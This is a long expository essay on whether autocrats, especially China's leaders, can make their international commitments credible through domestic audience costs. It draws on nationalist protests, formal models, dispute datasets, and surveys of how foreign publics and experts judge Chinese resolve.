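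Weiss accepts that propaganda is partly responsible for nationalist protest, but says that foreigners often overlook the anger that comes from ordinary people. The government has repeatedly stopped protests that nationalists wanted to hold, often badly damaging its patriotic reputation, which would be odd if the government were the only source of the protests. When it manages a protest closely, it is often trying to keep the crowd from getting out of hand. One activist told her that the government used people like him when it suited and otherwise suppressed them.

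It may not matter much where the anger came from, because people who learned to hate Japan at school can still be hard to control. *Gripped by Fear* (Stevens 2025) quotes a newspaper report in which a protester outside the Japanese embassy in 2012 said that for a government that had taught people to be anti-Japanese, stopping them would be "like slapping their own mouths". If many people feel that way, propaganda makes it more damaging for the government to back down.

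The government's control over individual protests is more damaging to Weiss's argument. A government that buses protesters in can probably also send them home, and a protest reveals less when the government has made it safer. Weiss recognises part of this problem. She thinks selective tolerance has made foreigners cynical, and that nationalist feeling would be more convincing if China allowed a more open debate about foreign policy.

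The government has also been good at ending protests when it wants to. Few Chinese leaders have lost their jobs because of nationalist protests. The most plausible case is Hu Yaobang, the Communist Party's general secretary. Students protested against Japan in 1985 and against the regime in 1986, and party elders forced Hu out in January 1987. Krosin and Shaver (2024), in *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs*, attribute the 1986 protests to what people saw as a weak response the year before. But the elders' main complaint was that Hu had been soft on liberal ideas, so Japan may have had little to do with his fall.

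Krosin and Shaver's other example is clearer. In 1992, Armenian forces killed hundreds of civilians in the Azerbaijani town of Khojaly. Crowds in Baku were already demanding a harder line against Armenia. After President Ayaz Mutallibov suggested that the opposition had inflated the death toll, protesters called for him to resign, and he did so within a week. But Azerbaijan had been independent for only a few months, and its police were far less able to suppress protests than China's.

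### When the government also controls the news

Formal models help show what must be true for protests to work as a signal. Ding (2018) models when a regime would promote costly protests if foreigners don't know who the protesters are. Krosin and Shaver also give the autocrat control of the media. In their model, citizens want to protest only if the autocrat values the disputed issue highly, and they have to follow the news to find out whether she does, which takes effort. The media always report it when she does, but she can also have them report it some of the time when she doesn't. Citizens know how biased the media are.

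More bias means that people learn less from the news, so fewer bother with it. Krosin and Shaver illustrate the model with an even chance that the autocrat values the issue highly. With their illustrative values, bias has these effects:

| Chance of a false report when she does not value the issue highly | Citizens who protest after a report that she does | Chance that the foreign government backs down | Chance that the protest turns on the regime |
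|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 71% | 25% |
| 10% | 32% | 56% | 10% |
| 20% | 17% | 41% | 3% |
| 33% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An autocrat who wants a big, persuasive protest needs fairly honest media, but a big protest is also the most dangerous kind. If she has little to gain from the dispute or a lot to lose from unrest, she does best to bias the news so heavily that nobody follows it and nobody protests. Heavy bias can also be her best choice when she is likely to win a war, because she then has less need to frighten the other side into giving way. Krosin and Shaver call nationalist protest a "blunt" tool because it endangers the regime that uses it, and a "soft" one because even the largest protest an autocrat can produce may be too small to work. This may help explain why autocrats so often go through international crises without nationalist protests.

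The model leaves out the part of Weiss's argument that matters most for commitment. In the model, a protest is equally likely to turn on the regime whether the autocrat fights or backs down, so that risk doesn't affect her choice. In the earlier example, the model would include the cost of 2 but not the additional 8. It also assumes that foreigners are more likely to back down when they see a larger crowd, without explaining why. Krosin and Shaver discuss the danger of backing down in front of angry protesters, but their equations don't include it.

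The model's citizens also behave differently from some real protesters. In 2012 some Chinese protesters were angry because they thought their government cared too little about the islands, but citizens in the model stay home when they think that. One-sided coverage in Chinese state media also seems to have helped bring people out. The model is more useful for showing how risky a protest can be than for explaining why Chinese people join one.

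### Quieter streets since 2012

The Chinese government has not allowed nationalist protests on the scale of those in 2012 again. Stevens describes a system that permits a good deal of nationalist anger online but tries to keep it off the streets, with censors blocking references to offline social protest. In 2023, state media spent months stirring up fear about Japan's release of treated radioactive water from the Fukushima power plant, and people responded with furious posts. In 2024, after a man attacked Japanese people at a bus stop in Suzhou and killed a Chinese woman who tried to stop him, some users praised the attacker. The authorities then required social media platforms to issue statements against extreme nationalism.

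The most recent dispute with Japan is a good test of whether the government still uses protest as a signal. On 7 November 2025, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China responded by warning its citizens against travelling to Japan and banning Japanese seafood again. It also banned exports of goods with military uses to a list of Japanese companies, as ChinaFile's *Is There An Off-Ramp for China and Japan?* (2026) notes. But two weeks after Takaichi's remarks, Nikkei Asia's *Xi Jinping hesitates to draw double-edged sword of anti-Japan protests* (2025) found no major demonstration. It argued that China's economy had been booming in 2012, but that people were now angry about high youth unemployment and falling wealth, and might use an anti-Japanese march to complain about both.

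Ordinary shoppers also seemed fairly relaxed. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Xi reins in nationalism as Chinese consumers embrace Japan goods* (2025) found people in Shanghai waiting up to 14 hours for a table at a new Japanese sushi restaurant. Hu Xijin, a former newspaper editor and one of China's best-known nationalists, told his followers to stay firm but rational. In 2012, by contrast, the clothing chain Uniqlo temporarily closed 42 Chinese shops, and a crowd in Xi'an beat a man for driving a Toyota.

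China did not soften its policy after preventing protests, which suggests that preventing them was not a sign that it wanted to compromise. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida 2026) reports that Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 metric tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 in the same months of 2026. A year after Takaichi's remarks, the Lowy Institute's *When it comes to Japan, China finds it hard to think straight* still reported no sign of Beijing giving way.

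Weiss's argument can accommodate this, because the dispute is about Taiwan. She had explained in The Diplomat that the Chinese government showed resolve there in other ways, since belligerent crowds might alienate Taiwanese voters and force it into military action. She also suspects that it shut down calls for protests against Vietnam in 2014 because it already controlled the disputed Paracel Islands and did not need to show more resolve. But the more reasons a government has for preventing protests, the less foreigners can learn when it does so. In 2025, for example, Chinese leaders may simply have feared unrest among the unemployed.

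Online nationalism has taken over some of the role of street protest. Stevens reports that leaders study opinion on the internet to judge how much freedom they have in foreign policy, and that people online often want a harder line than the government does. But censors can delete a post far more easily than police can clear a square, and foreigners can't easily tell how much of the online opinion the state has paid for or encouraged. The government also tends to step in when an online campaign threatens to move into the streets. In 2010, a petition against American arms sales to Taiwan disappeared shortly after people called for street protests. Angry posts may therefore influence Chinese leaders without giving other countries much reason to believe that those leaders can't back down.

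### Stopping a protest to show goodwill

Nationalist crowds can make a Chinese threat more credible because they want the government to be tougher, but they do much less to make a promise of restraint credible. If China promised to keep its ships away from the Senkakus, its leaders would have more to fear from protesters for keeping the promise than for breaking it.

Weiss's argument also applies to cooperation, because a government can show goodwill by stopping a protest. Doing so annoys nationalists and hurts the government's patriotic reputation, and a government with no interest in a settlement would have less reason to accept that. Stopping the protest also prevents a crowd from forming that would later make compromise dangerous. In 2001, both effects helped China and the United States reach a deal over the captured crew.

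When the government stops a protest, it suffers the political damage at once and suffers no more if it later changes its mind. Keeping students off the streets in April 2001 was good evidence that China wanted to settle that month. But it gave Chinese leaders no new reason to hold back a year later, and the students would hardly have punished them for taking a harder line.

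## The case against autocratic audience costs

The Chinese students who wanted to march in April 2001 cared how tough their government was on the United States, but probably cared much less about whether it kept its word. Sceptics think most audiences are like this, even in democracies. They also argue that even if people did care about broken promises, punishment would be less likely in autocracies because they lack a free press and independent institutions.

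Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 in *The Cost of Empty Threats* and found hardly any. They don't count the effect described in an early version of Jessica Chen Weiss's argument about Chinese protests as an audience cost. They say a hawkish public may well punish a leader for a weak policy, but would punish the leader just as much if there had been no threat. This is partly a dispute about definitions, because a government that lets an angry crowd gather has still made it harder to back down. But a public that punishes only weakness won't punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint.

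### Why leaders leave themselves a way out

A leader can break a commitment only if it was clear. In a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that bound a leader who wasn't already committed. Leaders usually warned of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be. Early in a crisis, leaders don't know how hard the other side will fight, so a firm ultimatum could force them into a war they don't want.

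A leader who backs down from a vague threat can also say that the opponent did something slightly different from what the threat covered, or that the response will come later. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in survey experiments that audience costs were much smaller when a president could point to new information. Presidents can also avoid making a public commitment. Baum (2004) argues in *Going Private* that they are likely to keep a crisis private when the strategic stakes are modest.

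The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in *Audience Costs* (2012). He studied great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. The course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* list twelve, from a war scare in 1875 to the Cuban missile crisis. Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders rarely tried to make it hard for themselves to back down, that their opponents took little notice when they did, and that other things explain the outcomes better. In 1878, for example, Benjamin Disraeli's government was ready to fight Russia if it didn't get satisfactory terms. Trachtenberg thinks it hardly mattered whether British opinion would have let Disraeli retreat, because he didn't want to retreat and had made no precise commitment that anyone could accuse him of breaking.

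### Suez, Iran, India and Cuba

The most convincing evidence for audience costs would be a public that opposed a threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this. They then examined four crises where they thought the theory was most likely to hold.

In October 1956, Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to pull its troops back from the Suez Canal and let their forces in. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within days under American financial pressure. In a September poll, 49% of British people had opposed such an ultimatum and 34% supported it. After the ceasefire, 53% approved of how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January because of his health, though some hawkish Conservatives may have encouraged him to go, and his party increased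 its majority at the next election.

These figures don't rule out an audience cost, because Eden might have been more popular if he had never issued the ultimatum. The critics' reasons are better evidence against one. The Labour opposition attacked the ultimatum when Eden issued it, not when he abandoned it, and the Conservatives who complained about the withdrawal had wanted to use force all along.

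President Carter suffered politically for his handling of the Iran hostage crisis. In January 1980, 58% of Americans already thought he should have taken stronger action. He threatened military action in April, a rescue attempt failed a week later, and he lost the election in November. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that he had failed to act on his words. But pollsters never asked about that failure, so people may have minded it more than the record shows.

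The 1962 war between India and China is especially relevant because China was the target of India's public stance. In 1959 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his government's uncompromising letters to China about their disputed border. The public was furious with China, and Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up territory. Snyder and Borghard think Indians were angry about Chinese encroachment and wrongly expected to win a war, rather than worried about Nehru's credibility, even though he seemed to have tied his own hands. Nehru also ordered troops forward in late 1960, when public interest had died down.

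China does not seem to have understood the pressure that the Indian press put on Nehru. According to research on a Chinese Politburo meeting in 1959, Mao Zedong took criticism in the Indian press as a sign that India's government supported the Tibetan rebels. A leader who can't tell a foreign press from a foreign government is unlikely to notice when the press constrains the government.

The Cuban missile crisis provides the best evidence for audience costs. In September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that the missiles were there, he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care. He thought the United States would run greater risks by doing nothing because he had said it wouldn't accept the missiles.

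Snyder and Borghard reply that Kennedy may have been thinking of foreign audiences, and that he issued the warning because American hawks were already pressing him. His defence secretary also pointed out that the administration had promised only to act, without saying how. Even so, Kennedy's remark is hard to dismiss. He seems to have wished he had never made the threat if he was going to have to back down, which meets Fearon's test for an audience cost.

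All four cases concern threats by democracies. If voters with a free press seldom punish inconsistency, it would be surprising if Chinese citizens did so more often. The cases are weaker evidence about a politburo, whose members may know what the leader promised in private and can judge how well the leader handled it. Research described in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) found that audiences care more about a leader's competence than about the country's reputation. This weakens one of Weeks's two reasons for elites to object to a broken commitment, harm to the country's reputation, and leaves the other, doubt about the leader's competence. But a leader who gains from breaking a promise may still look competent.

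### Punishments that leaders avoid

Supporters of the theory have a good explanation for why so few leaders seem to incur audience costs. Leaders who expect a heavy punishment try to avoid it, so historians mostly see cases in which the expected punishment was light. Kenneth Schultz pointed out this selection problem.

For example, suppose ten leaders would each gain 45 by making an empty threat. If they make it, the first will lose 10 at home, the second 20, and so on up to 100. Only the first four will make the threat. The average penalty facing all ten is 55, but a historian who looks at the leaders who suffered one will find an average of 25. (The numbers are invented, and they treat punishment as certain.)

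Snyder and Borghard accept that selection matters but think this defence goes too far. An audience cost can affect a crisis only if a leader risks incurring it. Leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, so what happens to them afterwards should provide some evidence. In the example, a historian who found no penalties at all would have good reason to doubt the theory.

Slantchev (2012) replies differently to Trachtenberg in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, arguing that if leaders avoid clear commitments because they don't want public opinion to constrain them, they must think that breaking one would be costly. It is then strange to say that their opponents are right to ignore such commitments. But Slantchev recognises that leaders can have other reasons for being vague. An open threat might provoke the opponent into attacking or bring other countries into the dispute.

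Two of Trachtenberg's own cases suggest that governments without full democracy can face punishment too. During a crisis over Morocco in 1911, the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling to strengthen his bargaining position. The government then suffered heavy political damage when it accepted what Germans saw as a humiliating settlement. In 1878, nationalist feeling pushed Russia's leaders into refusing concessions until they were close to war with Britain. When they gave way, the men responsible for the policy largely protected themselves, while the ambassador to London, Pyotr Shuvalov, took the blame and his career was ruined. An autocrat who can shift blame in this way has less to fear from breaking a commitment.

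Because of the selection problem, we can't safely conclude that audience costs don't exist just because few leaders are punished. But the selection problem isn't evidence that they do exist, since few leaders would also be punished if nobody cared about broken commitments.

### What citizens can find out

The case against autocracies in particular begins with whether citizens can learn enough about a policy to punish a leader for it. In Slantchev's 2006 model of this problem, the leader and an opposition know whether the policy is good or bad, but the citizens don't. Competent leaders are more likely to choose good policies, so citizens who learn that a policy is bad have reason to replace the leader.

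The leader first decides whether to continue or drop the policy. If the leader continues it, the opposition can support or criticise it, and the leader can respond to criticism with repression. The citizens then see an imperfect report of how the policy is going, which Slantchev compares to news from the media. They can normally replace the leader in an election, but after repression they can do so only through a costly revolt.

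Citizens learn very little from the politicians' behaviour in either autocracies or democracies, but for opposite reasons. In autocracies, where leaders can repress opponents with little harm to themselves, the opposition supports every policy out of fear. In democracies, where repression would do leaders more harm than good, the opposition can speak freely, but it wants office and so would like people to think every policy is bad, which means citizens learn nothing from its criticism.

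Citizens can trust the opposition only if repression has an intermediate cost. A leader with a good policy will then silence false criticism, but a leader with a bad one won't think staying in office is worth the cost of repression. The opposition therefore criticises only bad policies. Slantchev (2004), in *The Watchful Eye*, an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which this works only if the cost falls within a range less than 0.08 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1.

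A free press improves matters because it isn't trying to win office. Suppose that half of all policies are good, that leaders continue all of them, and that elections are free. In the model, the leader's chance of re-election then equals the probability that citizens think the policy is good. With invented figures for the accuracy of the news, this gives:

| Press | Good policies reported as successes | Bad policies reported as failures | Chance of re-election with a good policy | Chance of re-election with a bad policy |
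|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 90% | 90% | 82% | 18% |
| Government-controlled | 95% | 55% | 65% | 35% |

A bad policy reduces the leader's chance of re-election by 64 percentage points with a free press, but by only 30 with a controlled one. Citizens know that the controlled press is biased and discount its good news, but they still can't tell which reported successes are false.

Leaders who expect the press to expose them have more reason to drop bad policies. In another example from the 2004 paper, leaders facing an accurate press continue bad policies at most about 5% of the time, even when citizens strongly favour them. With an inaccurate press, they do so about 12% of the time when citizens are hostile and always when citizens are favourable enough.

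Other research points to the importance of the press. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that leaders can make credible commitments through audience costs only if the media are effective and independent, so being a democracy isn't enough. *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places* finds that leaders' threats are more effective in countries where several major parties compete and the public has good access to the media, since rival parties then have both a reason and a way to publicise a leader's mistakes. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* finds that a country's audience costs depend partly on press freedom, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries.

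If anything, the model overstates Chinese citizens' ability to punish their leaders. It assumes an election unless the leader has repressed the opposition, whereas Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out. In the model, people who can remove a leader only by revolting will tolerate leaders they would have voted against. But the model includes no foreign government or promise, so it can't show whether citizens would punish a leader for breaking a promise to another country. It also does little to weaken Weeks's argument, which doesn't depend on a free press.

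### Constraints that a leader can switch off

Foreigners can see nationalist protests for themselves, so protests might create audience costs even without a free press. Slantchev discussed the anti-Japanese protests of 2005 in China as a possible attempt to do this, but thought Japan's prime minister had good reason to be unimpressed. Protests give people practice in organising, so the Chinese government was unlikely to let the 2005 protests go on for long or get out of hand.

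Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, ask why autocrats so rarely expose themselves to domestic audiences if doing so can make them more credible. They argue that a country's institutions give its leader a default level of constraint, which is generally higher in a democracy. Leaders also have "agency space", the room to act before these constraints bind, and can use it to expose themselves to more constraint or protect themselves from it. Autocrats can sometimes become as constrained as democratic leaders, but getting there is usually harder and riskier for them.

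A leader who can add a constraint may also be able to remove it. Earlier, a leader kept a promise if the gain from breaking it, b, was less than the expected punishment, h × k × c. Now suppose the leader can prevent the punishment by paying s, perhaps by censoring the news or clearing a square. The leader will pay whichever is cheaper, and so keeps the promise only when

b < the smaller of h × k × c and s

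Suppose a leader would gain 10 by breaking an international promise but expects a punishment of 15 from the domestic audience. The leader keeps the promise. If the leader can prevent the punishment by giving up 4, however, breaking the promise brings a net gain of 6. Making the audience angrier won't make the leader keep the promise, because the leader can still prevent the punishment by giving up 4.

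Weiss would reply that s can be very high once thousands of people are in the streets. China's record is inconclusive. The government ended the 2012 protests quickly, but it did so while taking a tougher line on the disputed islands. Ending the protests while giving up the islands might have been far more dangerous.

The same reasoning applies to party elites. Unlike Khrushchev, Stalin could prevent his colleagues from threatening his position. A politburo's power to remove its leader today therefore does little to guarantee a ten-year promise if the leader can replace its members next year.

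An autocrat's commitment may still be believable in some cases. Autocrats may activate constraints rarely because doing so is dangerous, and that danger can make it a good signal when they do. But a foreign government can't assume that such a constraint backs an ordinary Chinese promise.

### Where the two sides disagree

Four questions divide the sceptics from those who think China's leaders can generate audience costs.

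1. **Do foreign governments respond to an autocrat's domestic risks?** Mao and Khrushchev seem to have had a poor grasp of the pressures on democratic leaders, and pressures inside an autocracy are usually harder to see. Statistics on past threats might help, although Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that the standard databases contain many disputes with no relevant threat.

2. **Can party elites punish the leader?** Weeks thinks they can if the leader doesn't control appointments and the secret police. Sceptics doubt that this independence will last if the leader wants to end it.

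3. **Would citizens punish a broken commitment, and would they hear of it?** Snyder and Borghard think people care about the policy rather than the inconsistency. Even if Chinese citizens do care about the inconsistency, censorship may keep them from finding out about it.

4. **Does any of this apply to promises of restraint?** Snyder and Borghard studied only threats, and Weiss's protesters usually want a harder line.

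## Whether foreign governments respond to an autocrat's domestic risks

Even if a Chinese leader would suffer at home for breaking a promise, the promise becomes more believable only if other governments know this and take it into account. Weeks argues that they can usually tell whether a leader is at risk. Researchers have searched the records of past military disputes for signs that governments act on this knowledge. More recently, they have asked people in other countries how they would judge China in a crisis. Nearly all of this work is about threats, so it bears on promises only indirectly.

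### How often countries resist a military threat

Weeks tested her theory on a standard data set of threats and uses of military force between states since 1816. For each of the 1,582 disputes in her sample, all from after 1945, she recorded whether the target responded with military action of its own. The reciprocation rate is the share of disputes in which the target does so. A target that thinks backing down would be too risky for the challenger should be more reluctant to respond with force, so challengers with high audience costs should have low reciprocation rates.

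When Weeks put all autocracies together, she found what earlier researchers had found, which was that democracies met less resistance. She then separated the autocracies by type and adjusted for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute. This gave the following estimates:

| Challenger | Predicted chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | 27% |
| Single-party regime | 27% |
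| Monarchy in which the royal family rules together | 27% |
| Other established non-democracies | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Single-party regimes met no more resistance than democracies did, while personalist regimes were about 1.8 times as likely as democracies to meet resistance. Only personalist regimes and autocracies less than three years old differed clearly from established democracies. The other estimates are less certain, and a military regime's threats could be as credible as a democracy's or much less credible.

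New democracies provide the most direct evidence that visibility matters, since foreigners cannot yet rely on their institutions. As Weeks expected, these countries met more resistance than established democracies did. But a new government may also be disorganised or short of money, which would encourage other countries to stand up to it.

Personalist regimes raise a similar doubt. Dictators who fear a coup often keep their armies weak, so other countries might resist them because they expect to win. Weeks replies that relative military power did not predict resistance among the other regimes, so hidden weakness probably doesn't explain the difference. The "other" non-democracies are harder to explain. This leftover group, which includes Iran after the fall of the Shah and apartheid South Africa, had the lowest reciprocation rate of all before any adjustments. Weeks had expected these regimes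 to generate audience costs, but only because nothing suggested that their leaders were unusually good at punishing critics.

Weeks also used the data to compare her theory with selectorate theory. A larger winning coalition was associated with less resistance from foreign governments, but the association was no longer statistically significant once she controlled for regime type. Foreign governments seem to respond more to regime type than to the number of supporters a leader needs, although the figures for coalition size are crude.

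These results held when Weeks left China out. That makes the 27% for single-party regimes more reliable as a general finding, but it is little evidence about China in particular. Weeks counted any mixture of party and personal rule as personalist, so the predicted chance that a country would resist a Chinese threat is 27% if one classifies China as single-party and 48% if one classifies it as personalist.

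### Disputes that contain no threat

Downes and Sechser cast doubt on this whole line of research in 2012 because its data sets contain so few real threats. An entry might record a skirmish between border guards or the seizure of a fishing boat, where neither government made a demand and so neither had a commitment to break.

They also objected that reciprocation is a poor measure of whether a threat worked. Suppose a country receives an ultimatum to hand over an island. If it keeps the island but moves no troops, it counts in the data as not having resisted. If it puts its navy on alert and then hands over the island, it counts as having resisted, even though the threat succeeded.

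Downes and Sechser examined more than 200 demands that states backed with threats of force between 1918 and 2001. They found that threats by democracies were no more successful than threats by other states.

Weeks also found that democracies have no general advantage. But her evidence that single-party regimes are as credible as democracies relies on reciprocation, the same measure used in the older evidence that democracies are more credible than autocracies. If reciprocation doesn't measure credibility, both findings are doubtful. Equal success also has two possible explanations. Autocrats and elected leaders may both face substantial audience costs, or neither may face enough to matter, as Snyder and Borghard believe.

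Another problem, according to Gibler and Hutchison's *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace* (2011), is that democracies and autocracies get into different kinds of disputes. Many disputes in the data are clashes, in which two countries' armed forces fight each other and it may be unclear who started it. A clash involves both sides by definition, so the target always counts as having reciprocated. Non-democracies are listed as the initiator in 353 of the 451 clashes.

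An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose democracies and autocracies each start 100 disputes, and 5 of the democracies' disputes and 20 of the autocracies' are clashes. If every clash counts as reciprocated and targets resist in 30% of the other disputes, the reciprocation rate is about 34% for the democracies and 44% for the autocracies, even though other countries find them equally credible. Personalist regimes would look less credible than single-party regimes for the same reason if they had more border clashes.

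Using reciprocation to measure credibility can also make a threat look more credible than it was. In 1854, Venezuela occupied a Dutch island for months before the Netherlands noticed. Because the Dutch did not respond, an analyst using this measure would conclude that Venezuela had made a very credible threat. According to Gibler and Hutchison, cases like this are common in the records of China's disputes with Russia and Japan.

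The larger difference is that established democracies seldom have disputes over territory with each other. Between 1946 and 1992, only 2 of the 23 disputes between fully democratic countries concerned territory, compared with 31 of the 74 between pairs of less complete democracies. Territory matters because people care a great deal about their homeland. A government that gives up part of it without a fight may not survive, so it may resist even a threat that it fully believes. Gibler and Hutchison found that when democracies did make territorial challenges, they fared no better than non-democracies and often did worse.

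Many of China's most serious disputes are about territory. India or the Philippines may resist a Chinese threat because it values the land or the reef highly, even if it doesn't doubt China's resolve.

States also rarely back down. In a sample of 1,463 disputes that Gibler and Hutchison cite, one side backed down in only 123. Researchers therefore have few cases in which a leader could have incurred an audience cost.

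Dispute records are even less informative about promises of restraint. If a country promises not to build a weapon and keeps its word, there may be no dispute to record. If it breaks the promise in secret, the breach will not appear in the records unless it leads to a military confrontation. The data can't show whether other governments trusted the promise because of the leader's position at home.

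### An estimate for each country

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to avoid some of these problems by estimating audience costs from how countries behave over time. In their model, every month each of two countries chooses peace, a threat or other crisis-level action, or an attack. The more hostile of the two choices determines whether they begin the next month at peace, in a crisis or at war. A country that steps back from a dispute while its opponent continues it incurs an audience cost.

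The model lets this cost differ between countries. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated the values that best explained the behaviour of 179 pairs of countries over 180 months. The estimates depend mainly on how often a country starts disputes and how often it backs out of them. Since 97% of the recorded actions were peaceful, a few unusual months can greatly change a country's estimate.

They then looked for the political features that best predicted the size of the cost. The averages below are in the model's own units, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. A higher number means a larger cost.

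| Type of country | Average audience cost |
|---|---|
| Not a strict autocracy, no international rival, and either a directly elected leader or a free press | 17 |
| Not a strict autocracy, with at least one international rival | 14 |
| Autocracy with legal provisions for removing the leader | 12 |
| Not a strict autocracy, no rival, no directly elected leader and no free press | 11 |
| Autocracy without such provisions | 8 |

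Democracies had higher audience costs on average, but the difference was smaller than many people would expect. Having a rival seemed to reduce these costs, perhaps because voters give their leaders more freedom against a dangerous enemy. Consistent with Weeks's distinction among autocracies, personalist leaders had lower audience costs than democratic ones, while civilian regimes whose party restrains the leader had costs at least as high as democracies.

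Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco name China as an example of the autocracies that have legal provisions for removing their leader, the group that averages 12. They also rank about 125 countries by each country's estimate, and China is near the middle, next to Kenya and Australia. On the face of it, this is good evidence that Chinese leaders had something to lose by backing down.

This evidence has three limitations. The data end in 2007, five years before Xi Jinping became leader. A legal provision for removing a leader may have little effect if nobody would dare to use it. The estimated cost is also much broader than the punishment people at home would impose for breaking a commitment. It covers anything that makes it unpleasant to retreat first, including damage to the country's position abroad, and it can fall even on a country that made no threat but gave way when another country challenged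 it.

The study also can't show whether foreign governments notice audience costs, because its model assumes that governments know each other's costs. In 75% of cases, raising one country's audience cost made its opponent more likely to back down, and in 84% it made the opponent less likely to start a dispute. These effects could be much smaller if the opponent didn't know about the increase, for example if a Chinese leader became more vulnerable and US officials didn't realise.

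For promises of restraint, the model penalises the wrong action. In the model, a country incurs an audience cost only when it de-escalates, but a government that breaks such a promise by seizing territory or threatening a neighbour is escalating. China could therefore have a high estimated audience cost and still face no punishment for breaking a promise of restraint.

### How China's neighbours judge its threats

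Asking foreigners is a more direct way to find out whether they respond to an autocrat's domestic risks. Many governments in Asia routinely follow what Chinese people write online about their countries, so they evidently think it might be informative. Andrew Chubb, a political scientist at Lancaster University, has led a series of surveys on how people interpret such posts.

Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, analyse 2022 surveys of 13,051 people in Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. Most respondents read that a Chinese government ship had accidentally collided with one of their own country's in disputed waters, killing several people. Respondents in India and Kazakhstan read instead about an accidental clash between border patrols. Chinese forces were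 at the scene and wanted to arrest the other side's commander. Both governments had kept the standoff secret, but China was privately threatening economic punishment and, if necessary, military force.

On average, respondents put the chance that China would use force, even at the risk of war, at 64%. They thought it equally likely that China would impose serious economic punishment, and put the chance that it would eventually back down at 47%. Australians, New Zealanders and Vietnamese gave the highest estimates for force, at nearly 70%, while Indians and Kazakhs put it at about 58%.

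These are high figures for threats that the Chinese public knew nothing about. Ordinary citizens can't punish a leader for backing down from a secret threat, so respondents must have had other reasons for taking it seriously. (Party elites might have known about it, but the survey did not mention them.) People who thought China was militarily strong put the chance of force about six percentage points higher than others did. Respondents' feelings about China mattered about as much:

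| Respondent's feelings about China | China will use force | China will impose serious economic punishment | China will back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 68% | 67% | 41% |
| Neutral | 61% | 61% | 47% |
| Warm | 61% | 63% | 55% |

People who disliked China were more likely to believe its threats. Chubb and colleagues can't tell whether dislike makes people see China as resolute or seeing China as resolute makes people dislike it. Either way, a government that looks resolute may be most convincing to the foreigners least willing to compromise with it.

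### What changes when the Chinese public finds out

The same surveys then introduced a domestic audience. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, which Chubb wrote in 2023, respondents learned that the Chinese government had made the crisis public. Each person also read one further piece of news, either that China's foreign ministry had issued a public threat, that Chinese people were calling for war online, or that there were mass protests in Chinese streets. Respondents then answered the same questions again.

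The news had no consistent effect. Of the respondents, 43% raised their estimate of China's resolve and 39% lowered it. People generally became more convinced that China would impose economic punishment and would not back down. But more people lowered their estimate of the chance that China would use force than raised it, possibly because they saw China as a cautious bully that prefers to fight where its own citizens aren't watching.

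In Singapore, Taiwan, Malaysia and Kazakhstan, people tended to take Chinese threats more seriously after the Chinese public became involved, while people in Australia, South Korea and Vietnam tended to take them less seriously, especially military threats. The Vietnamese were particularly sceptical of anger on the Chinese internet. They also live under a communist party, and may know how such a government can manipulate online opinion.

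The results for street protests partly support Weiss's argument that protests show resolve. Protests generally convinced people that China would not back down, but did less than online anger or official threats to convince them that it would escalate. Australians, New Zealanders and South Koreans seemed to think protests would let Chinese people release their anger and so make war less likely. Only Singaporeans tended to see protests as a sign that China would escalate.

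The survey also asked whether the respondent's own country should send military reinforcements, look for a compromise, or stand firm despite the economic cost. Between 60% and 65% of people gave the same answers as before, while nearly 20% became more favourable to sending reinforcements and 17% less so. Chubb concludes that Chinese public anger is more likely to provoke foreigners than to deter them, but the margin is narrow. Support for reinforcements rose significantly in Australia, Malaysia, Taiwan and Kazakhstan, while people in Japan and the Philippines became more interested in compromise, and New Zealanders moved towards both.

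Because every respondent received some kind of news between the two rounds of questions, the survey can't show how many would have changed their answers simply from being asked twice. It also combines the government's decision to go public with the public's reaction, so it is hard to say which mattered.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese anger can harden opinion abroad. In 2016, South Korea agreed to let the United States deploy the THAAD missile defence system there. China encouraged a wave of anti-Korean feeling and a long boycott of Korean products and tourism. According to the Asia Society report, this almost certainly strengthened South Korea's commitment to THAAD in the short term, though it may have discouraged similar decisions later.

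### Experts take Chinese opinion more seriously

Ordinary citizens don't decide how their country responds to a crisis, and they may know little about Chinese politics. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) put similar questions to 799 specialists in international affairs, including former officials and policy advisers. They came from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, India, Australia, Britain and the United States, and answered in late 2023 and early 2024.

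These experts responded much more strongly than the public had. After China went public, they consistently raised their estimates of the chances that it would use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down. While the crisis was secret, American experts had been the most confident that China would back down. Once the Chinese public was involved, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than experts in Asia to raise their assessments of China's resolve.

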